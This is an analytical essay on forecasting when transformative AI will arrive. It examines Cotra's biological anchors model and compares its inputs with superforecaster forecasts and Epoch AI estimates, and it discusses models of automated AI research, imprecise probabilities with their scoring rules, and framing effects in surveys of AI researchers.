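For 2044, the overall probability is 0.5 × 83% + 0.4 × 12.5%, or 47%, and the median is about 2045. The probability rises by 2.8 percentage points a year while compute is only in anchor A's range, by 4.4 where the two anchors' ranges overlap, and by 1.7 once compute is only in anchor B's range.

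Changing the weights has little effect on the median, which moves from about 2045 to about 2046 if the expert gives A 40% and B 50%. The growth rate matters far more. If compute grows tenfold every year, the median is 2032.

The same calculation gives a rough check of Cotra's own numbers. She assumed that compute prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year and reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2048. Her full model gave a 46% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2050, and she gave 2050 as her own median.

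However, TAI could arrive before or after the compute for it becomes affordable. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the compute was affordable. She expected it to understate the chance after several decades, because researchers might find another route by then. For her 2050 median, she assumed that these effects roughly cancel in between.

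### Measurements and judgments

Parts of the model rest on measurements. Researchers already knew the size of the genome in bytes, past chip prices, and how many operations existing networks perform per parameter. For progress in algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. The study found that the compute needed to match a 2012 classifier had halved about every 16 months.

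Cotra used her judgment for the rest, including the range of horizons, the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor and all the weights. The measured trends also required judgment. She thought progress towards TAI would be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark that researchers were trying to beat, so she lengthened the 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years.

The report therefore contains an elicitation in which Cotra was both analyst and expert. She consulted technical advisers, but the conclusions are hers, and no facilitator asked her the questions that SHELF uses to test an expert's answers. She did say which other weights she would find reasonable, such as 25% instead of 10% for "none of these". If she had made that change and reduced the other weights in proportion, the chance of affordable TAI by 2050 would fall from 46% to 38%.

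### Other forecasters' inputs

Several questions in the 2022 XPT tournament covered similar inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left its distribution for the compute requirement unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 |
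| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

These inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending was the biggest cause. Cotra had worked backwards from what companies might pay for a system that could transform the economy, up to a limit of 1% of GDP, whereas many XPT forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

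Hadshar also calculated results from aggressive and conservative versions of the superforecasters' inputs, which she treats as the ends of a 90% interval around the group's median.

| TAI affordable by | Cotra's inputs | XPT median | XPT aggressive | XPT conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

The XPT's questions didn't exactly match Cotra's inputs. Forecasters estimated the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The questions about algorithmic progress covered only image classification, and only up to 2030.

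The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this did little to bring the date forward. A likely reason is that Cotra's model limits how far algorithms can reduce each requirement. Without such a limit, effective compute would reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2055, according to a rough calculation from the superforecasters' inputs. If algorithms can cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, the date becomes 2080. The analyst's choice of limit can therefore matter as much as the forecasts.

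The tournament also asked about advanced AI directly, and Hadshar reports the answers in a companion post. One question asked when a single system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Other questions, some from a survey after the tournament, named the year and asked for a probability:

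| Superforecasters' medians | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for TAI is affordable (Cotra's model with XPT inputs) | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% | not asked | 75% |
| AGI exists (survey) | not asked | 13% | not asked |
| World output rises more than 15% in a year (survey) | not asked | 3.75% | 3% |

The computed 20% for 2050 is close to the direct answer about Bostrom, but this is probably a coincidence because the events are different. Extremely fast growth is closer to what Cotra meant by TAI, and the computed probability for 2070 is nine times the direct answer for such growth. The direct answers also make growth above 15% less likely by 2100 than by 2070, which is impossible.

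The superforecasters' answers may be consistent despite the gap. Hadshar thinks they probably wouldn't accept the assumptions of Cotra's model, and none of them forecast the compute requirement. They may have thought TAI needed far more compute, or that cheap compute would not be enough to produce it. To test whether decomposition and direct questions give the same result, an analyst would have to ask the same people for every part, including the requirement and the chance that something outside the formula prevents TAI.

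### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will accelerate the research that improves them. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included this in his 2023 compute-centric model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, he took the compute requirement from Cotra's method and divided software and hardware research into many tasks. The forecaster then estimates the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of the tasks and that needed to automate all of them.

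If the gap is a factor of 10⁴ and effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, closing the gap takes about seven years. In Davidson's model, progress across the gap speeds up because each newly automated task adds to the effort going into better chips and algorithms. Effective compute then grows faster, which leads to more automation. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI's GATE model also uses Cotra's method to estimate the compute requirement and includes automated research.

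The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced the biological anchors with a trend in what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates coding. It then simulates how automation speeds up research on the way to superintelligence. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point.

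Even with the anchors replaced, the model still requires judgment. It has 33 parameters, and one of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effort than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters.

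Simple arithmetic shows why the parameter matters so much. Suppose an Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the next doubling will take four months. If every doubling takes equally long, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. All three assumptions imply nearly the same progress over the next few months, so it is hard to tell from recent data which one is right.

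### Spreads, correlations and curves

Cotra gave a very wide distribution for the compute requirement, but she forecast prices, spending and algorithms each as a single growth path. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that this made the model overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the related point that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the other inputs. A reader could change the growth rates by hand, but the headline distribution did not include any uncertainty about them.

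Cotra did allow for one important correlation. A model that runs on more compute usually has more parameters and so needs more training data. In her neural-network formula, a tenfold increase in F raises the training requirement almost a hundredfold. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about F has a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and α is 0.8. If P rises and falls with F, the two together contribute a standard deviation of 3.6 powers of ten to the result. Treating them as independent would reduce this to 2.6 and make the tail much too thin.

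The growth rates probably move together as well. A boom in AI raises spending and draws more researchers into improving algorithms, though demand for chips can also push up their price. If each of the three rates has a standard deviation of 0.05 powers of ten a year, their combined standard deviation after 25 years is 2.2 powers of ten if the errors are independent and 3.75 if they are perfectly correlated. An analyst who adds spreads to Cotra's growth rates should therefore ask how one rate would change if another were higher than expected.

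The choice of curve can also strongly affect the result within a single anchor. Cotra considered training that mixes tasks of different lengths. In one version, a share q of the data covers tasks that last about a second, the same share of what remains covers tasks ten times as long, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and makes the compute requirement about 150,000 times as large. Cotra had no data on transformative systems to help choose between these values.

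*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent institutions test influential compute-centric models with the same rigor that is applied to climate models. These institutions would challenge the main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur.

### Objections to the anchors themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the approach altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a change of method that no estimate of algorithmic progress could capture. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner.

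*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make, especially about how its compute estimates relate to an overall view of timelines. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific weaknesses he has heard people raise, but argues that the anchors are useful for setting limits on the date. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up part of what Cotra produced, because someone who trusts the model only to set limits has no reason to trust its 46% for 2050.

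Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, argued that the model was mainly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If compute keeps growing, it will eventually pass any requirement. Astral Codex Ten replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when this happens, but accepted Nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

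He also argues that the strange anchors mattered less than critics thought, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the model's estimates. He is right about the median, which already falls in the medium-horizon anchor. His argument is less convincing for the tails, because the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have only a quarter of the weight but supply most of the probability of TAI at low levels of compute. Removing them would make an early date look much less likely.

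### How the forecasts of the inputs turned out

In 2023, Hadshar made a first check of these forecasts against estimates by Epoch AI. By those estimates, a dollar already bought more compute than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected for 2024 or 2025. Cotra's revised figure was closer. Epoch AI's estimate was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, but that interval was for the group's median, so the miss doesn't show that individuals were overprecise.

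Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the cost of the largest training run was already above the $35 million that the superforecasters forecast for the end of 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra forecast for 2025, so it was between $35 million and $100 million. The superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date, but spending still exceeded their forecast within months.

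Astral Codex Ten's retrospective includes more recent figures, which John Crox took from Epoch AI for a 2025 review of Davidson's model. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. Their forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but they had ignored the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. Over five years, the total gap compounds to a factor of about 230.

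(Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of only a little over 2 times a year, because she expected spending to rise fastest before then.)

| Source | Years to halve the requirement | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2–3.5 | 1.2–1.4 times |
| XPT superforecasters | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.3 | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate of December 2022 | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
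| Epoch AI's estimate in the retrospective | 0.63 | 3 times |

Cotra would have been closer if she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure without adjusting it. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that readers might want to adjust in either direction. The superforecasters did better than she did on algorithms and worse on spending, so neither forecast was better overall.

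Even the latest estimate of algorithmic progress involves judgment, because analysts have to choose which tasks to measure it on. Astral Codex Ten notes that the apparent speed varies tenfold depending on whether researchers study an easy task or a hard one, and says that this explains much of Cotra's error. The figure of 3 times a year is therefore less certain than the figures for chip prices, which an analyst can look up.

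When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's inputs had given only an 8% chance of affordable TAI by 2030. The correction supports decomposition, since a direct forecast of 2050 would not have revealed which belief was wrong. The 2030 date could still be wrong, because the corrected model keeps the old assumptions about how much compute AGI needs and depends on the recent growth continuing.

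### The missing observation

Nobody has observed how much compute TAI requires. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 10.7 times a year would raise that to about 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute by 2025, which is the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Since TAI hasn't arrived, an analyst could now cut off the lower part of that anchor's distribution, as Cotra did using AlphaStar's compute. But the lifetime anchor had only 5% of the weight, so this would barely change the combined distribution.

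Astral Codex Ten goes further and rules out the short-horizon anchor, because METR finds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This inference is doubtful. METR measures how long a person needs for a task, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for each data point in training. Cotra thought skills learned from short examples might carry over to longer tasks, and if they do, a model trained with short horizons could still be transformative.

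The anchors with more weight have not yet been tested. If effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, it will reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2031. If TAI has not arrived by then, that would be evidence that it requires more compute or that the obstacle is something other than compute. If TAI arrives sooner, the compute used to train it will be an upper limit on the requirement, since a smaller training run might have been enough.

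## The case against asking for one precise distribution

The methods described so far assume that a forecaster has one distribution, or that an analyst can compute one from the forecaster's answers. Some critics reject this assumption. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that people can't always say whether one outcome is more likely than, less likely than, or as likely as another, and that they should sometimes leave the comparison indeterminate.

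DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made this argument in an online exchange with one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. Suppose a forecaster is choosing between 40 and 50 years as the median time until some capability arrives, and either has no reason to prefer one or has reasons for each and can't say which are stronger. DiGiovanni thinks this forecaster should keep 40, 50 and everything in between as possible medians. But between 2030 and 2060 as a median for AGI, he would trust his impression that 2060 is too late.

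He objects to how exact published distributions are, not how narrow they are. A forecaster can be very unsure of the date and still name 2043 as the median, and he questions that exactness. Intuitions deserve trust only as far as feedback has trained them, and nobody has had feedback on the arrival of AGI. Good results on other questions show that people can forecast with some precision in some fields, but not how much of that precision carries over to forecasting AGI.

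Others in the exchange replied that forecasters have coped reasonably well with increasingly unprecedented events. The AI 2027 forecaster agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs precisely, but said that explicit numbers make the reasoning more transparent than words do. This is a good defence of publishing numbers, but it doesn't explain why forecasters should give a single median, since a range of medians is also numerical.

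In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton argues that most people already accept imprecise probabilities in principle. If a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, we would find the answer silly. Clifton concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in a given case. The example is a good argument against eight-digit precision, but someone could accept it and still think that rounding to the nearest 5% is enough for AI timelines.

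### Lower and upper probabilities

The formal alternative is a set of distributions. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, define the lower probability of an event as the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability as the largest. Suppose a forecaster can't choose between these two curves for the arrival of some AI capability, or any mixture of them:

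| By the end of | Faster curve | Slower curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| 2035 | 45% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% |
| 2050 | 75% | 50% |
| 2075 | 90% | 75% |

The forecaster puts the probability of "by 2035" at 20% to 45%, and of "not by 2035" at 55% to 80%. The median could be anywhere from about 2037 to 2050.

A forecaster who says "20% to 45% by 2035" is giving a range for the probability itself and attaches no confidence level to it. This range is easy to confuse with a 25% to 75% interval of years, which comes from a single distribution and contains half of its probability. That interval runs from 2031 to 2050 on the faster curve and from about 2038 to 2075 on the slower one.

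Someone can have a wide interval of years and still have precise probabilities. If we draw at random from 100 slips of paper, one for each year from 2027 to 2126, the 50% interval spans 50 years, but the chance of drawing 2035 or earlier is exactly 9%. Conversely, an engineer may be sure that a chip will ship in 2035 or 2036 but unable to say whether 2035 has a 20% or a 45% chance.

The lower and upper curves also leave out some of what the forecaster believes. Both curves in the table put 30% between the end of 2035 and the end of 2050, so the forecaster gives a precise probability for that period. A reader who had only the bounds for each year could conclude only that this probability is between 5% (50 − 45) and 55% (75 − 20).

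### A questionnaire with blanks

In bisection, an analyst treats two ranges as equally likely when a forecaster can't choose between them. This inference can fail. If a forecaster can't say whether arrival is more likely before or after 2040, and has the same trouble with 2050, the inference makes both years medians, which is impossible if the years between them have any probability.

*A Protocol for the Elicitation of Prior Distributions* (Lins and Campello de Souza, 2001) describes a method that doesn't require the expert to answer every question. The expert first sets a minimum and maximum for the quantity. The analyst divides that range into 20 equal parts and asks 42 questions about which of two intervals is more likely to contain the quantity, starting with the two halves and moving to narrower intervals. The expert can leave questions blank but can't answer "equally likely", because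 that would require infinite precision. Each answer rules out some distributions, and a computer then finds which of the remaining distributions have the lowest and highest means.

A shorter version shows how this works. Divide 2027–2066 into four decades, and suppose the expert gives three answers:

- Arrival is more likely in the first two decades than in the last two.
- It is more likely in the first decade than in the second.
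- It is more likely after the first decade than during it.

Although the expert has never mentioned a percentage, the answers imply a 25% to 50% probability of arrival in the first decade, through the end of 2036. The first two answers set the lower bound, and the third sets the upper bound.

Lins and Campello de Souza measure vagueness by the area between the two extreme cumulative curves, as a share of the graph's area. In the short example it is 31%, falling to 25% if the expert adds that the third decade is more likely than the fourth. They tried the full questionnaire on a cardiologist, who judged a 49-year-old man's blood pressure from facts such as his weight and occupation. The cardiologist answered every question except the last, which compared the lowest tenth of the range with the highest, and his vagueness was 13.75%. Since he left only one question blank, most of that figure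 probably reflects the coarseness of the questions rather than his indecision.

The method's final set is also flawed because it contains only the two extreme distributions and their mixtures. In the short example, neither extreme puts any probability on the third decade, so no mixture does either, although the expert's answers allow up to 50% there. The analyst can avoid this by computing the lowest and highest probability for each interval separately. For AI dates, the questionnaire would also need an interval for "later or never".

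### Why an interval is hard to score

A strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the only best one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, announced that no such rule exists for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, the full paper, published in 2012, found that no real-valued, continuous scoring rule for probability intervals is strictly proper. In other words, if the score is a single number that never jumps when the report changes slightly, some forecasters will have no reason to report their true interval.

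It is hard to score both precise forecasts and ranges in a way that gives people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a rule scores precise forecasts by squared error, so a forecast of 30% loses 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Suppose the rule also assigns "20% to 45%" a loss of 0.49 if the event happens. If the range loses 0.09 or more when the event doesn't happen, a forecaster can report 30% instead and never do worse. If it loses less than 0.09, people who believe exactly 30% do better by reporting the range. Choosing a number other than 0.49 doesn't help, because the same problem then arises with some other precise forecast.

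In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of the philosopher Jim Joyce's views are incompatible: that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and that they should be imprecise. Someone who has other grounds for imprecision, such as thin evidence, can accept the theorem and conclude only that intervals are awkward to reward.

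### Ways around the obstacle

Abdellaoui and colleagues use bets instead of a score. They show a person an urn of 100 red and blue balls. The person knows only the minimum number of each colour. They look for an urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. If that urn has at least 20 red and at least 55 blue balls, the other 25 could be either colour, so the chance of red is between 20% and 45%, which is also the person's interval for the event.

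An ordinary urn with known contents would not reveal the interval, because many people dislike unknown odds. In the researchers' model, a person values a bet on the event as highly as a known chance of

α × lower probability + (1 − α) × upper probability

where a higher α means more caution. With an interval of 20% to 45% and α at 0.8, a bet on the event is worth a known chance of 25%, and a bet against it is worth 60%. A person with an interval of 25% to 40% and an α of 1 would give the same two answers. With the partly unknown urn, α affects both sides of each comparison equally and cancels out.

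The researchers tested the method on 233 students. In one experiment, 101 of them bet on the colour of a chip from a bag after learning the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. All but two gave intervals with an average width above zero. When half of the earlier draws had been green, 49 of 51 students gave a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100, as they should. Other students gave lower and upper cumulative curves for winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, or for marks in two entrance exams. Their intervals were wider for the exam with the less predictable marking, but the difference in width between the two cities was not statistically significant.

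The procedure is slow. Each event takes up to 24 choices before a final check, so a five-point curve could take 120 choices. The procedure also relies on people considering each bet separately. Students who realised that their report affected which bets they might face could have gained by giving an extreme interval such as 0% to 100%, though only one student did so for more than half of the events.

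Asking people to state an interval is much quicker than inferring one from their bets. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a survey that asked over 1,000 people for intervals about dementia, and another that asked about 50 scientists for intervals about climate tipping points. In their own experiment, stated intervals were similar on average to those from bets, but were wider when students had seen 100 draws. The correlation between a student's average widths under the two methods was only 0.23, so a stated interval is a poor guide to how imprecise a particular expert's beliefs are.

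Another solution randomizes the scoring. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the decision-maker collects the set of distributions and then randomly draws a rule for turning it into one forecast to score. If forecasters knew that the rule would be to take the midpoint, an interval of 20% to 45% would earn the same score as one of 30% to 35%. When the rule could be any of many, both ends of the interval can affect the score, and the paper proves that the resulting score is strictly proper.

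Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary scoring rule but ask for every forecast the person finds acceptable. If a forecast counts as acceptable when it is best according to at least one of the distributions the person considers possible, the answers reproduce that set of distributions exactly. If the person accepts only the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, the answer is a single number. Under squared error, someone with an interval of 20% to 45% would then report 45%, the value in that range closest to 50%. An analyst who asks a cautious expert for one probability may therefore get the end of a range and mistake it for a best guess.

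### Does a decision need one number?

Defenders of precise forecasts point out that decision-makers have to make a trade-off anyway. Suppose a government can fund a programme that costs 30 and is worth 100 if the capability arrives by 2035, and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is −10 if the probability is 20%, and 15 if it is 45%. A range of 20% to 45% therefore doesn't settle whether to fund the programme, but the government still has to decide.

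This drawback of imprecision doesn't mean that the expert should supply a single number. A government can fund the programme without believing that the probability is above 30%, because it may prefer to risk wasting the money. An expert who reports 33% has in effect made that choice for the government, and readers of the forecast can't tell that the expert has done so.

A range of probabilities is often precise enough to make a decision, because every value in the range favors the same choice. The philosopher Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, roughly the time a book needs to have an effect. He concludes that a book project keeps 80% of its original value. If he could say only "10% to 40%", the book would keep between 60% and 90% of that value, and he should still write it if his next-best project were worth 50%. The imprecision would matter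 only if the alternative were worth between 60% and 90%.

### Is a vague forecast unaccountable?

The objection that vague forecasts are harder to score is largely right. A forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" is never wrong. If a forecaster gives many events a "20% to 45%" chance, any frequency within that range is consistent with the forecasts, so the test is much less strict than for someone who says 33% each time.

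An analyst can still score both ends of a range. Under squared error, "20% to 45%" loses between 0.30 and 0.64 if the event happens, and between 0.04 and 0.20 if it doesn't. Publishing both scores gives forecasters a reason not to make their ranges needlessly wide, though it doesn't guarantee honesty. The objection is also weaker for AGI than for weather, because a precise distribution for AGI can't be fully scored for years either.

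### Can a wide curve express ignorance?

Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is one broad distribution. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years from now. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027 and is known for expecting AI soon, has a broad distribution. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that the forecaster has no idea when such AI will arrive. He thinks this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but is a better summary than "four years".

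This is a good answer to people who quote a single year. A single distribution can also record how much evidence lies behind a probability. Suppose two of four chips drawn from one bag were green, and 50 of 100 from another. Someone who initially thought every possible mix equally likely would give the next chip from either bag a 50% chance of being green. Drawing one more green chip raises that to 57% for the first bag and barely changes it for the second.

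But a broad curve still gives an exact probability for any period. Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, and DiGiovanni would ask why it isn't 20% or 35%. Widening the curve doesn't solve this, because there are many ways to spread probability out. Spreading it evenly over the next 100 years gives a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, while spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years gives 48%. People may describe either curve as a statement of ignorance, but a government would act very differently on the two.

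Giving a range instead of a single probability raises a similar problem. A forecaster who can't justify 33% over 34% probably can't justify 20% over 21% as the lower bound either. The exact bounds matter less if every value near them leads to the same decision, but a forecaster whose bound is close to a decision threshold has the same problem as with a single probability.

If a model has explicit inputs, the analyst can find some bounds with little effort by running it with every set of inputs that the forecaster considers reasonable and reporting the lowest and highest results. For example, the two weights that Cotra found reasonable for "none of these" would give "38% to 46%" for affordable transformative AI by 2050, and varying the growth rates as well would widen that range.

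## Whether different questions get the same distribution

A forecaster with one settled distribution would give points on the same curve however an analyst asked. Someone who names 2045 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely should also answer "50%" when asked how likely AGI is by 2045. If the answers differ, the way the question was asked influenced at least one of them. AI Impacts tested for this in ESPAI, its survey of AI researchers, by randomly assigning each person one kind of question.

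### Fixed probabilities against fixed years

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. A random half received fixed-probability questions about dates and the other half received fixed-year questions, and each person got the same kind throughout. The two groups should therefore have held much the same beliefs on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

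The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, one group gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For the other milestones the last deadline was 50 years. The 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake, and the organisers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

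The table shows the median answers. The figures in brackets come from drawing straight lines between the first group's answers.

| Chance of HLMI within | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability group | 10% | (23%) | 50% | (77%) | 90% |
| Fixed-year group | not asked | 10% | 30% | 50% | not asked |

The fixed-year group's forecasts took twice as long as the other group's to reach both a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI. A government asking for the chance of HLMI within ten years would have heard 10% from the fixed-year group and about 23% from the other.

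Grace and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, a procedure the next section examines. The averaged curves reach 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probability group and after 34 years for the fixed-year group. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight in the published forecast, which produced a 50% chance by 2047, or 24 years after the survey. Using only the fixed-probability answers would move that date seven years earlier, and using only the fixed-year answers would move it ten years later.

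The same effect appeared in the first ESPAI survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe the two forms as logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the curve. Yet the 352 researchers who responded in 2016 gave different answers to the two forms on every prediction question, as had people in the pilot studies. The fixed-probability form had a coefficient of −0.34 in a regression of the logarithm of each person's median waiting time for HLMI that controlled for region, seniority, gender and citations. That corresponds to a wait about 29% shorter, though the size of the effect was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1% to 49%). Region had a larger effect, as people who had been undergraduates in North America expected to wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

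*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which fixed-probability questions produced forecasts 57% shorter than fixed-year questions did. The fixed-year forecasts were therefore about 2.3 times as long, which is close to the factor of two in 2023. The surveys measured the effect differently, so the figures don't show that it has grown since 2016, but it has gone in the same direction each time.

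Changes over time are safer to interpret than the dates themselves, as long as the mix of questions stays the same. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years. A year later even the fixed-year group, which gave later dates than the fixed-probability group, forecast 34 years, so the shift towards earlier dates holds for either question form. Comparing surveys that use different forms is riskier. Müller and Bostrom asked only fixed-probability questions, so a reader comparing their dates with those from a fixed-year survey could mistake the effect of the question form for a change of opinion.

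### Every task against every occupation

The description of the milestone makes an even larger difference. In 2023, 774 respondents answered questions about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL arrives when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups received the same instruction to think about feasibility.

A machine that outperforms people at every task would outperform surgeons at every task in their job, so HLMI seems to imply FAOL. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or only a little later if a job is more than the sum of its tasks. In all four surveys, however, the forecasts put FAOL long after HLMI. AI Impacts sent out the most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),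 an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the survey's main dates.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

This gap has persisted. Measured in years, it has narrowed since 2022, but it is larger than ever relative to the expected wait for HLMI. Portfolio gives only a combined date for each milestone, so it doesn't show whether the effect of asking about fixed years has also persisted.

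In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted, so the FAOL answers may allow for wars or bans on research. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037, while FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037. To explain the whole difference, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have been ready within 14 years of the survey.

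The FAOL group had also just forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that they wouldn't have thought of when reading "every task". Grace and colleagues also suspect that people picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations that respondents named give this idea little support. Computing and mathematics received the most mentions, with 91, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49.

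Results from 2016 suggest that asking about even one job can produce a later forecast. Respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away but the automation of AI research 124 years away. Those who had studied in Asia gave 30 and 109 years. AI research consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should already be better at it. The respondents who had studied in Asia also expected FAOL after 104 years, five years before they expected machines to replace AI researchers, although FAOL includes AI researchers. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so the five-year contradiction may be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for the gaps of 50 and 79 years.

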